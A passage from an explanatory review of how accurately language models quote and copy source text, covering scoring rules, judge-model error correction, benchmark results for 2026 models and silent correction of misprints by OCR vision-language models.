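A quotation has to be at least two-thirds as long as the passage to reach 0.8. If it is less than a third as long, it counts as inaccurate even if the model copied it perfectly. The 46-character source sentence would score 0.17 if it were quoted perfectly from a 500-character paragraph. Subramanian and colleagues report that 36 to 49% of the models' quotations were accurate, but those figures may depend as much on how long the quotations were as on how well the models copied them.

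The name of a test doesn't reliably show how strict it is. In Kartáč and colleagues' veterinary study, a fuzzy check that allows ellipses accepted slightly fewer of Claude Opus 4.6's excerpts than an exact check did (87.3%, against 88.5%), so the fuzzy check must reject some quotations that match exactly.

### Tokens, quotations or claims

The same errors can produce very different rates depending on what a researcher divides them by. If a model writes 100 quotations of 200 tokens each, and 20 of the quotations contain one wrong token each, the error rate is 0.1% of tokens but 20% of quotations.

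A third option is to measure the share of claims that have a verbatim quotation attached. Claims here are the statements in an answer that need support. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that 66% of GPT-4.1 mini's quotations were verbatim, but only 36% of its claims had a verbatim quotation. Many of its claims had no quotation, and the per-quotation rate excludes them. GPT-5.4 mini scored higher per claim (96.5%) than per quotation (94.5%), because a claim with two quotations needs only one of them to match.

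Counting supported claims requires a rule for matching quotations to claims. In the study's main results, a quotation supports only the nearest claim before it. This greatly lowers the score of GPT-4.1 mini, which tends to put its quotations at the end of the answer. When the researchers let a quotation support up to five preceding claims, the model's score for the same output rose from 36% to 63%. The stricter rule is better for readers who want to check each sentence as they read, but the lower score partly reflects where the model puts its quotations.

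Word error rate divides errors by the total number of words, so it can hide important errors that affect only a few words. In one test, Lee, Ak and colleagues scrambled the letters in about 7% of the words in English documents and had models extract the text from images of the pages. A model that silently corrected every scrambled word and copied the rest perfectly would have a word error rate of only about 0.07, even though it got every scrambled word wrong. The researchers therefore also counted errors on the scrambled words alone.

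Some studies exclude failures. Lee, Ak and colleagues compared error rates only on documents that a model had processed successfully in every condition, so that refusals and endless repetition wouldn't distort the comparison. That is reasonable for their purpose, but one small model's Chinese results cover only 255 of 500 documents, and someone choosing a transcription tool would want to know about the other 245. The content-selection study excludes any passage that can't be matched to the source, so a fidelity rate based only on the remaining passages would omit the worst misquotations.

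Even when the measurement rules are fixed, a model's rate of verbatim quotation varies from run to run because models choose some of their tokens at random. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran each model three times, and 56.5%, 55.8% and 59.3% of Claude Haiku 4.5's claims had a verbatim quotation. A gap of two or three percentage points between two models with scores like these may be noise.

### Chance matches and damaged sources

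Short quotations can match by accident. The words "blood pressure" occur throughout a guideline on hypertension, so an invented quotation of just those two words will pass an exact-match check. The ten-character minimum for each fragment of an elided quotation removes the worst cases, but it is low. Both fragments of "Patients with … blood pressure" are long enough, so the quotation would pass in any section where those phrases occur in that order, even if they are pages apart and about different patients.

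Searching more text raises the risk that an excerpt will match by chance. Kartáč and colleagues looked for each excerpt first on the lines the model had cited and then anywhere in the source. With the wider search, the share of exact matches for Mistral Small 4 rose from 42% to 50%. Most of the extra matches are probably genuine quotations with the wrong line numbers, since the excerpts averaged 128 characters, far too long to match by chance. If the excerpts had been two or three words long, it would be much harder to tell genuine quotations from chance matches.

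Errors in the source text cause the opposite problem, where a faithful quotation fails. Most programs check quotations against text extracted from a PDF, and the extraction is often imperfect. If the printed page breaks "agreement" across two lines, the extracted text may read "agree- ment". A model that quotes "agreement" then matches the page but fails all three of the clinical study's tests, while one that copies "agree- ment" passes. Page numbers in the middle of a sentence and columns that run together have the same effect. The model that repairs the word has drifted by the strict definition of quotation from context, because it changed the text it was given, but a reader with the printed document would consider the quotation correct.

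Speech transcription can also alter the text. McCammon gives an example in which the written record has "Clause 8 of Rule XX" but software transcribed the audio as "Clause 8 of Rule 20". An exact quotation of one version would not match the other.

Sometimes a model writes part of the reference text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o describe every figure and table in their guidelines in words, and added those descriptions to the source. If GPT-4o misread a dose in a table, a model that copied the wrong dose would pass, and one that gave the printed dose would fail. Finding out how many failures have causes like these requires comparing a sample of them with the original document by hand.

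### Using a model to sort the failures

A failed match can be anything from a missing comma to an invented sentence, and sorting thousands of them by hand is tedious, so researchers often use another language model to do it. In a study by Ellis and colleagues, after automatic tuning of its instructions on labelled examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the clinicians' final ratings of harm in 90% of 50 test cases, far more often than any similarity measure did. Results depended heavily on the choice of model. With the same instructions, agreement beyond chance was 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.14 for the small Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A model's accuracy in one study is therefore weak evidence of how well a different model would do, or how well the same model would do on a different task.

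The judge's mistakes also don't cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain why with two quantities from medical testing. Applied to a search for invented quotations, sensitivity is the share of real inventions that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. The share it flags is then

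flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Kartáč and colleagues published enough detail about their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to correct its fabrication rates for its own errors. Of the 100 failed matches they labelled by hand, 19 were fabrications. The precision and recall they report imply that Gemini caught 16 of the 19 and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 81, so its sensitivity was about 0.84 and its specificity about 0.975. If such a judge flags 5% of a model's failed matches as fabrications, the corrected figure is about 3%, and nearly half of the flagged cases are false alarms. If it flags 30%, the corrected figure is about 34%. Uncorrected figures therefore understate the difference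 between careful and careless models.

The hand-labelled sample limits how accurate the correction can be. With only 19 fabrications in the sample, the judge's true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 62% to 94%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In one of their examples, with a weaker judge, narrowing the interval to under ten percentage points takes about 200 labelled cases.

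*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines another problem that arises when researchers apply a single estimate of a judge's accuracy to several models. If the judge detects one model's errors better than another's, the corrected rates can still be biased and can even rank the two models in the wrong order. This could affect a correction of the veterinary figures, because the 100 labelled cases came from the pooled outputs of six models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the six, so it sorted its own failures as well as the other models'.

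The judge's reliability matters more when more quotations fail the match and reach it. Gemini mislabeled 11% of failed matches. At that rate, a judge mislabels about half a percent of all quotations if 5% fail the match, and about 5% of them if 45% fail. Programs should therefore do as much of the matching as possible with fixed rules, which give the same answer every time, and leave only the rest to a model.

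## How often do current models misquote text they have been given?

Models from 2026 usually get every word right when they quote a sentence or two from a document in their context. Two large tests from that year, one on medical guidelines and one on veterinary papers, collected about 23,000 quotations from 19 models. For most models, 0% to 9% of quotations differed from the source by more than formatting or a marked omission, compared with 21% to 38% for four weaker models. Longer passages with a prescribed start and end are much harder to reproduce. In a third test, the best off-the-shelf model returned contract clauses perfectly in only 56% of cases.

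### Short quotations from medical guidelines

Zhang, Chen and colleagues built a question-answering system on four American guidelines, which cover the prevention of heart disease, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o mini wrote 222 questions, three for each of 74 subsections. One asked about a fact, one about a particular patient, and one about how to discuss a decision with a patient. DeepSeek V4 Flash then picked the relevant sections for each question. All 14 models received the same sections, so differences in searching can't explain their different scores.

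Each model had to answer in two or three short sentences and follow every clinical claim with a marker containing the section's identifier and "a SHORT verbatim passage" from that section. The passages averaged between 108 and 208 characters, depending on the model. The table gives results for 11 of the 14 models. The total includes quotations that matched only after normalisation or with an ellipsis.

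| Model | Quotations | Exact (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 682 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,065 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 845 | 97.4 | 99.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 673 | 96.7 | 99.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 960 | 94.3 | 97.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 717 | 93.0 | 99.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 807 | 90.0 | 97.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 676 | 88.5 | 94.5 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 713 | 61.7 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 450 | 55.8 | 66.2 |
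| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 783 | 44.8 | 69.0 |

The other three models (Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash) had totals between 98.8% and 99.7%.

Gemini 3.8 Flash made no errors in 682 quotations, but that doesn't prove it never makes any. A model that misquotes one time in 250 would still have about a one in fifteen chance of making no errors in 682 quotations. At the other end of the table, roughly 240 of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations failed even the loosest check.

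Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute the three low scores to the models' small size. Size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 mini is also small and it outscored the full-sized GPT-5.4. GPT-5 mini is also older than Claude Haiku 4.5. Reasoning, the working that many models write out before they answer, doesn't seem to explain the scores either. GPT-4.1 mini was the only model without it, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was allowed a lot of reasoning and still had the lowest exact rate. Presumably the companies' training methods matter more, though that can't be tested with this study.

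These conditions are close to ideal for a model. GPT-4o mini wrote the questions from the guidelines, so each question had an answer in them, and the models worked from clean text.

### Exact quotations that don't prove the claim

The same study also tested whether the quotations support the claims in the answers. For each claim with at least one verbatim quotation, a judge model saw the question, the claim and its quotations, and decided whether the quotations supported every point in the claim. Claude Opus 5 gave at least one verbatim quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims.

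| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation (%) | Claims the quotations fully support (%) | Same, after adding evidence from the sections supplied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.5 | 36.4 | 86.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
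| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Most of the unsupported material is detail that the quotation doesn't mention. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, from 12 weeks of pregnancy, to lower her risk of pre-eclampsia. The guideline passage it quoted gives the dose and the purpose but not when to start. Of the 401 claims that Claude Opus 5's verbatim quotations did not fully support, 347 contained such additions. Another 40 were worded more strongly than the guideline, for example with "must" instead of "should". For every model, quotations very rarely contradicted the claim.

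The missing detail was usually in the text the models had received. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash search the supplied sections for a passage that supported it, and checked that each passage returned was verbatim. DeepSeek found one for 316 of the 345 partly supported claims by Claude Opus 5 that contained an unsupported addition. Counting these passages raises Claude Opus 5's share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1% (last column of the table). Claude Opus 5 was therefore mostly drawing on the guidelines, but it quoted too little of them for a reader to check the answer from the quotations alone.

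One reason is that Claude Opus 5 writes long sentences. More than half of its quoted claims were at least 35 words long, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's, and a long claim needs more evidence. But length explains only part of the gap, because even among claims under 25 words, the quotations fully supported 59% of Claude Opus 5's and 81% of GPT-5.4's.

The instruction to quote a short passage was also part of the problem. When the researchers asked instead for a passage that supports "EVERY point the claim makes", the share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4. The quotations became about a quarter longer. Most models copied the longer passages just as accurately, but the share of GPT-5 mini's claims with a verbatim quotation fell from 99.1% to 94.7%, a bigger change than the differences among its three runs under the original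 instructions would suggest.

To check the judge, two of the paper's authors labelled 70 cases without seeing its verdicts. One agreed with the judge on 64 cases and the other on 62. A stricter judge, Grok 4.3, lowered every model's score but left GPT-5.4 far ahead of Claude Opus 5. The headline figure for Claude Opus 5 is also slightly low by chance, since it scored 43.4% and 43.2% in two more runs with the original instructions.

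### Excerpts from veterinary papers

For the veterinary test, Kartáč and colleagues sampled user queries from a commercial question-answering service for vets, then filtered and paraphrased them, leaving 67. For each query, a search system supplied up to ten articles from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Six models answered each query and had to support every claim with at least one excerpt, giving the source's identifier and line numbers. The models produced 12,653 excerpts, or about 31 per answer.

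In the table below, the second column counts excerpts that match the cited lines exactly. The third also allows ellipses and matches anywhere in the cited source. The last three columns break down the remaining excerpts and were calculated by subtracting neighbouring figures in the published results.

| Model | Exact (%) | Exact or with ellipses, anywhere in the source (%) | Formatting differences (%) | Faithful paraphrase (%) | Invented (%) |
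|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3 | 94.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5 | 88.6 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.4 | 87.8 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 93.6 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4 | 86.9 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5 | 55.5 | 6.6 | 23.4 | 14.5 |

GPT-5.4 scores a mediocre 80% on exact matches, but it often shortens a passage and marks the cut with an ellipsis. When the check allows for these cuts, GPT-5.4 scores nearly as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

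The models differ most in how often they invent text, the error that matters most. An average answer by Mistral Small 4 had about 32 excerpts, of which four or five were at least partly made up. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced roughly one invented excerpt in every 30 answers. It used far fewer excerpts per answer, so it had fewer chances to get one wrong, but its rate per excerpt was still only about one-seventieth of Mistral Small 4's.

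Gemini 3.1 Pro did the sorting, and its error rate is about one in ten. Correcting for its known mistakes would raise Mistral Small 4's rate of invention to about 16% and barely change the others.

### Copying a prescribed passage

In both medical tests, the models could choose what to quote. The benchmark by Zhang, Gao and colleagues removes that freedom. The instruction identifies a passage, and the answer must reproduce all of it and nothing else. There are four tasks:

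- **Contracts.** The model extracts several named clauses from a contract filed with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission.
- **Scientific papers.** The model returns a passage about methods or samples from a biomedical article, given the section heading and the opening words.
- **Code.** The model briefly explains a block of Python code from a well-known open-source project, then reproduces the block.
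- **Random keys.** The model copies a long string of random characters laid out like the private keys that programmers use to log in to servers.

The scoring ignores blank lines and spaces at either end of the answer, and some indentation differences in code. Any other difference fails the whole item. The table shows the percentage of perfect answers before any extra training.

| Model | Contracts (141 items) | Papers (145) | Code (229) | Random keys (250) |
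|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.0 | 77.2 | 97.4 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41.8 | 80.0 | 90.8 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 33.3 | 80.0 | 65.5 | 81.2 |
| Ministral 8B | 19.2 | 41.4 | 96.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 77.2 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.7 | 68.3 | 54.2 | 53.6 |

Of the three models that Zhang, Gao and colleagues describe as frontier models, only DeepSeek-V4-Pro fits the description. GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were the smallest and cheapest models in their families when they came out in 2025, so the table is a poor guide to what the leading companies' best models can do.

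The paper describes two failures in detail. In one, the model copied a random key correctly except that it wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv". In the other, the model had to return a full description of how researchers had inserted genes into cells. It copied the first sentence correctly and stopped, leaving out the next one, which says that the control cells received an empty vector (a carrier without the gene).

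### What the contract score measures

DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied 248 of 250 random keys perfectly but only 79 of 141 sets of contract clauses. That's odd if both tasks measure copying, because the keys seem harder. The only key printed in the paper has more than 600 characters, and a model couldn't guess any of them from the others, whereas contracts are full of stock phrases.

The benchmark's appendices suggest that much of the contract task is about something else. Choosing the wrong clause is probably rare, since the instruction gives each clause's heading. But the model has to return all the clauses together as a JSON object, a structured format that programs use to exchange data. Each clause needs a prescribed label, and the answer must include the headings and keep the original line breaks and indentation. The printed example asks for four clauses, which come to more than 400 words. One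 mistake in any of them fails the item. If every item had four clauses and the model got each one right independently with probability *p*, then

*p*⁴ = 0.56, so *p* ≈ 0.87

A score of 56% per item would correspond to about 87% per clause.

The reference answers have problems too. In the contract example, the reference answer includes a document number from the foot of a page, "201380721_5", in the middle of a sentence of the survival clause. A model that left the number out would fail, even though it would produce the clause that the parties signed. In the scientific paper example, the reference answer omits the reference marker "[33]", which is in the source, so a perfect copy would fail. If many items are like this, no model could get a very high score on papers without learning the benchmark's conventions. That might be why four very different models all scored between 77% and 80% on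 them.

The results of extra training support this reading. After Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 658 contract examples, its contract score rose from 5.7% to 90.1%. When they trained it on 2,250 random keys, its score for keys rose only from 53.6% to 56.0%. Accurate copying was apparently hard to teach this model, so the simplest explanation for the contract gain is that the examples taught it where clauses end and what the output should look like.

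CopyGen, the researchers' method for improving copying, adjusts a model's token scores as it generates text. It raised Ministral 8B's score from 42.8% to 100% on random keys, but only from 19.2% to 22.7% on contracts. A version of CopyGen trained on papers and code, but not on contracts, didn't improve Qwen3-8B's contract score.

Some of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 62 failures on contracts could still be real drift. In the guideline study, 6% of the model's short quotations matched only after normalisation, and a 400-word answer has many more places where such a change could occur. The benchmark counts a straightened quotation mark as an error, which can't happen with the random keys because they contain no quotation marks. The paper doesn't sort the failures by cause, so it's unclear how many would matter to a lawyer. The 56% is best read as the success rate for the whole task, which includes finding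 the clauses, cutting them at the right place, formatting them and copying them.

### Why the rates differ

Whether a model chooses its own quotation makes the biggest difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was tested in both the guideline study, where 99.2% of its quotations passed, and the copying benchmark, where 77% of its passages from scientific papers and 56% of its sets of clauses passed. Boundary errors are possible only when the boundaries are fixed beforehand, because a model that picks its own quotation can stop anywhere and a search of the source will still find the words. Self-chosen quotations are also short, which leaves less room for errors.

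The measured rate also depends on the matching rule. GPT-5.4 is the only model in both the clinical guideline study and the veterinary study, and its exact-match rates were 94.3% and 80.2%. When both checks allow ellipses and formatting differences, the rates are 97.4% and 96.5%, so the model was about equally reliable in the two studies. The gap in exact-match rates came from ellipses, which the model used in the veterinary answers but hardly ever in the clinical ones, perhaps because the clinical instructions asked for short passages that needed no trimming.

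*TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test of whether models' answers comply with professional codes of ethics, used a judge model to flag violations and quote the offending words from each answer. Of 1,343 quotations, 837 (62%) matched the answer exactly. Another 288 failed to match only because the judge had left out formatting symbols, such as the asterisks that mark bold type. The judge had shortened or reordered 133 more, and 85 weren't in the answer at all. The misquotation rate is therefore 38% if every inexact quotation counts, and 6% if only those absent from the answer do.

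Models also misquote more when the source text is damaged. *ORCHID* (2026), a project that collects thermodynamic measurements from research papers, gave Claude Opus and Gemini Flash the same 127 requests for values and asked for supporting quotations. Claude Opus quoted verbatim in 546 of 553 cases (99%) and Gemini Flash in 306 of 388 (79%). Both models' errors were concentrated in passages corrupted by stray control characters, which are invisible codes left over from the PDF. In the same passages, Gemini Flash lost minus signs, which would turn −5 into 5. On the clean text of the medical guidelines, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash quoted exactly at least 98.9% of the time. *ORCHID* may have used a different version of Gemini Flash, so the state of the text might not explain the whole gap.

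The wording of a request can also affect how well a model scores. When Zhang, Gao and colleagues reworded the instruction for scientific papers, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 77% to 56% with one version and was 78% with another. For code, its score was 80% with the original wording and 71% and 90% with the two reworded versions. Sampling tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one changed the scores by less than two points. A benchmark that uses a single prompt can therefore make a model look much better or worse at quoting than another prompt would, and repeating the run would not reveal this.

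Accuracy also depends on the kind of text. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that leading models that accurately copy random strings fail on strings that repeat one character hundreds of times. None of the three larger studies tests text this repetitive, so their rates shouldn't be applied to long tables of near-identical rows.

There don't seem to be comparable figures yet for the flagship models released since September 2026. The largest models probably quote at least as well as their predecessors, but newer small models may not. In the guideline study, GPT-5.4 mini misquoted the guidelines about six times as often as the older GPT-5 mini.

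## Why do models correct errors they were asked to keep?

Current models quote medical guidelines accurately, but those guidelines are edited documents with few mistakes. When a source does contain an error, a model can misquote it by correcting the error. Silent correction means doing this without saying so. The usual explanation is the language prior, the model's learned expectation of what text looks like.

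### Two pulls on one word

Suppose a user asks a model to repeat this sentence exactly:

*We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions.*

"Prios" is a misprint for "priors". When the model reaches that word, the source sentence in its context raises the score of "prios", because the copy has matched the source so far and "prios" comes next. Training raises the score of "priors", because it is a real word that fits and "prios" hardly ever occurs. The source margin at that word is how much the source raises the score of "prios" minus how much training raises the score of "priors".

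Scores are logarithmic, so a 14-point lead makes a word about a million times as likely as its rival. If training favours "priors" by that much, the source has to favour the rival by more than 14 points to outweigh it. At an ordinary word such as "language", training and the source favour the same token, and the margin is large.

A larger model learns standard English better in training, which strengthens its tendency to correct errors, but it may also be better at following the source. The hypothetical numbers below show how accuracy could fall and then recover as models grow.

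| Model | Pull towards "prios" | Pull towards "priors" | Margin | Chance of "prios" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12 | 10 | 2 | 88% |
| Medium | 14 | 15 | −1 | 27% |
| Large | 22 | 15 | 7 | 99.9% |

This is a simplification. A network doesn't keep two separate totals. It may also split "prios" into pieces such as "pri" and "os", in which case the contest takes place at the second piece.

### Evidence for the prior

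Models do better at mechanical tasks when the correct answer is likely text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could restore sentences whose words had been put in reverse order. GPT-4 succeeded 97% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure is the same. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found the same effect in o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The model decoded a simple cipher with 92% accuracy when the hidden message was most probable and 47% when it was least probable.

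Some evidence also suggests that models have two copying mechanisms. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one place in a text to another. Some heads copied the next token, whatever it was, while others copied the meaning of a whole word. The researchers disabled the 32 strongest token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B and asked it to copy a sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire*. The model changed the narrator's slightly odd "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and dropped "not without pleasure". It could still copy lists of English words, but it failed on random tokens, which have no meaning to copy.

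The undamaged model copied Nabokov's sentence perfectly, so the experiment shows how a model copies when its token-copying route is weak. It doesn't establish that models copy this way in ordinary use.

### The Resisting Correction task

The "prios" sentence comes from a contest for tasks at which larger models do worse, which McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe in *Inverse Scaling*. One of the 11 winners was Resisting Correction, a set of 7,344 examples by Joe Cavanagh, Andrew Gritsevskiy and Derik Kauffman. Each prompt contains an instruction to repeat the input, two ordinary sentences with correct copies, and then a sentence with an oddity, such as a misprint, a singular changed to a plural, or one altered word in a famous quotation. The prompt ends partway through the copy of this last sentence, just before the odd word. The test compares the probabilities the model gives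 to the odd word and the usual one, so guessing would score 50%.

Small models usually favoured the word in the source, but larger ones did so less often. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models have a stronger prior for grammatical sentences, which is harder to override. But four families of models (PaLM, OPT, Gopher and Chinchilla) showed signs of U-shaped scaling, where accuracy falls with size and then rises again. Chinchilla was the only family whose largest model beat its smallest.

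Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, found that accuracy on Resisting Correction generally rose with both size and training in Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The exception was the largest model, which was among the best at the task until its accuracy fell late in training. So even among the models of 2023, larger ones did not always correct more.

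McKenzie and colleagues found that accuracy fell more steeply with size in two series of models tuned to follow instructions, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. This result is more surprising because repeating a sentence is such a simple instruction. Perhaps the people who rated answers during tuning rewarded polished text, but the contest didn't test that. The researchers also gave Anthropic's models the prompts as plain text instead of the dialogue format they were tuned on, which may have affected their scores.

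In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) retested the Resisting Correction task on three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. All three did better when they reasoned more before answering, perhaps because written reasoning lets a model identify the misprint and infer that it should stay. This suggests that the weakness isn't permanent, but it doesn't overturn the 2023 result, because the retest varied the amount of reasoning rather than the size of the model.

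### FaithC4

The most detailed recent evidence comes from models that perform optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of images of text into digital text. Traditional OCR software recognises the characters with little or no help from a language model. A vision-language model (VLM) instead generates the text token by token from the image, so its language prior can affect the transcription.

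Lee, Ak and colleagues, at Amazon, built a benchmark called FaithC4 to measure that influence. It has 1,455 single-page documents taken from web text, 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. The researchers altered about 5% of the characters on each page in one of three ways:

- **Scrambling** shuffles the letters inside a word, so that "standard" becomes "sdanartd". They didn't use it for Chinese.
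- **Visual substitution** swaps letters for similar-looking ones, as in "stsndord".
- **Random substitution** replaces every letter, as in "xkpmewqi".

The altered text appeared in clear print on a clean page, so the odd spelling was always legible. The 15 systems were eight general-purpose VLMs, five VLMs specialised for OCR and two traditional programs, Tesseract and docTR. The general-purpose models were asked for all the text, with no mention of errors.

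On English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate by at most 0.7 percentage points for the traditional programs, 3.4 points for the specialised VLMs and 6.9 points for the general-purpose ones. These increases include every kind of mistake, so the researchers isolated silent correction by sorting the errors on altered words and counting how often the output was the original, unscrambled word. The table shows the results for ten systems on scrambled English words, and its last column is the product of the other two.

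| System | Scrambled words transcribed wrongly (%) | Share of those errors that restored the original word (%) | Scrambled words restored, approximate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional) | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| docTR (traditional) | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.49 | 1.65 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37 | 23.99 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00 | 27.35 | 0.8 |
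| LightOnOCR-2-1B (specialised) | 1.96 | 53.69 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95 | 31.33 | 1.2 |
| olmOCR-2-7B (specialised) | 4.81 | 58.63 | 2.8 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40 | 46.37 | 4.8 |

The percentages in the third column must be shares of the errors, although Lee, Ak and colleagues describe them as shares of all the scrambled words. Together with the percentages for the other kinds of error, they add up to 100%, so the total can't include words copied correctly. Their description would also mean that olmOCR-2-7B corrected more than half of the scrambled words, but it got fewer than 5% of them wrong. When the percentages are read as shares of the errors, InternVL3.5-4B corrected the largest share of scrambled words, about one in twenty.

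These lower figures still support the idea of a language prior. A program that misreads "sdanartd" by accident is very unlikely to produce "standard". Neither traditional program ever restored an original word, while several VLMs did so in a quarter to more than half of their errors.

The researchers conclude that stronger priors produce more rewriting. Gemini-3-Flash doesn't fit that account easily. It restored nothing, although its prior for English is presumably at least as strong as those of the small open models that did. It may get much stronger evidence from the page. Size alone doesn't bring that improvement. In a separate test of the Qwen3.5 family, the error rate on unaltered pages fell from 0.39% with 0.8 billion parameters to 0.17% with 27 billion, but the extra errors caused by scrambling stayed between about 1 and 1.8 percentage points, with no steady trend.

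### Errors in untouched words

The altered words also made models less accurate on the rest of the page. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40% of words wrong on the original pages. On pages with scrambled words, it got 2.93% of the *unscrambled* words wrong, or 7.3 times as many, the largest increase the paper reports for a general-purpose VLM. The error rate of the specialised olmOCR-2-7B rose ninefold, from 0.42% to 3.76%. Gemini-3-Flash's rate rose by a factor of only 1.2, and the traditional programs' rates rose by factors of 1.2 to 2.7 across the three kinds of alteration.

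About 93% of the words on a scrambled page had not been scrambled, so they account for roughly nine-tenths of Qwen3-VL-4B's errors there. Someone who checks only the misprints in a transcription will therefore miss most of the errors. Lee, Ak and colleagues suspect that the errors in unscrambled words have the same cause as the corrections, because models that restore more scrambled words also tend to make more errors elsewhere. That could be right, but a prior for normal English should not damage normal English words. The error count includes missing words, so an odd word may instead sometimes make the model skip or garble a whole stretch of text.

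### What happens inside the model

To find out where the corrections arise, the researchers highlighted one word in each of 500 English documents and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored the original word in 4.9% of the scrambled cases and 6.0% of the visual ones, but never after random substitution, which leaves no recognisable word.

The model restored short scrambled words most often. It restored between 7.6% and 10% of those with four to six letters, 3.2% of those with seven, and none of the 138 longer ones. It restored only about 20 words in all, so the exact cut-off could be due to chance. The trend makes sense, since a scrambled short word often still looks much like the original, as "form" does for "from", while a long word can become unrecognisable.

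Lee, Ak and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity for each altered word with its activity for the original. Qwen3-VL-4B has 36 layers, which process the input one after another. The activity was almost identical through layer 12 and began to diverge at layer 16. By the last layer, the similarity (where 1 means identical) had fallen to 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for visual substitutions and 0.32 for random ones. In several layers, the model also gave more attention to a scrambled word than to the normal one, up to about twice as much. The researchers therefore argue that the model detects the odd spelling and rewrites it anyway.

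Of the 20 words the model restored, 19 were in the quarter of cases where the last layer's activity was most similar to its activity for the original word. The paper reports a correction rate of 4.66% for that quarter, but this is the 19 corrections as a share of the whole sample. The rate within the quarter was nearly one in five.

The researchers treat the similarity as something that allows rewriting, but it could instead be a sign that the model is already about to write the correction. They measured the activity just before the model wrote its answer, and the last layer largely determines what comes next. If the model is about to write "standard", its last layer should look much as it would if the page had contained "standard".

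### Telling the model not to correct

In a further test, the prompt warned two of the models about typos and scrambled words and told them to transcribe everything exactly as it appeared. Scrambling then added 1.07 percentage points of word errors for Qwen3-VL-4B, down from 2.04, and 1.04 points for Qwen3.5-4B, down from 1.48.

The warning also made both models slightly worse on clean pages, where Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate rose from 0.29% to 0.66%. With both effects counted, its total error rate on scrambled pages fell by about a quarter, from 2.33% to 1.73%. The warning is worth adding when the source probably contains errors, but it doesn't guarantee an exact copy, and it may do more harm than good on clean text.

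Turning on reasoning as well made little difference, but neither model actually wrote any reasoning, so this says nothing about whether reasoning would help.

### Old documents

Silent correction is riskiest for archivists and historians. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 17 OCR systems on 175 pages from a Uruguayan archive, mostly typewritten reports from the military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. They prompted the systems that accepted free-form instructions to preserve the original spelling.

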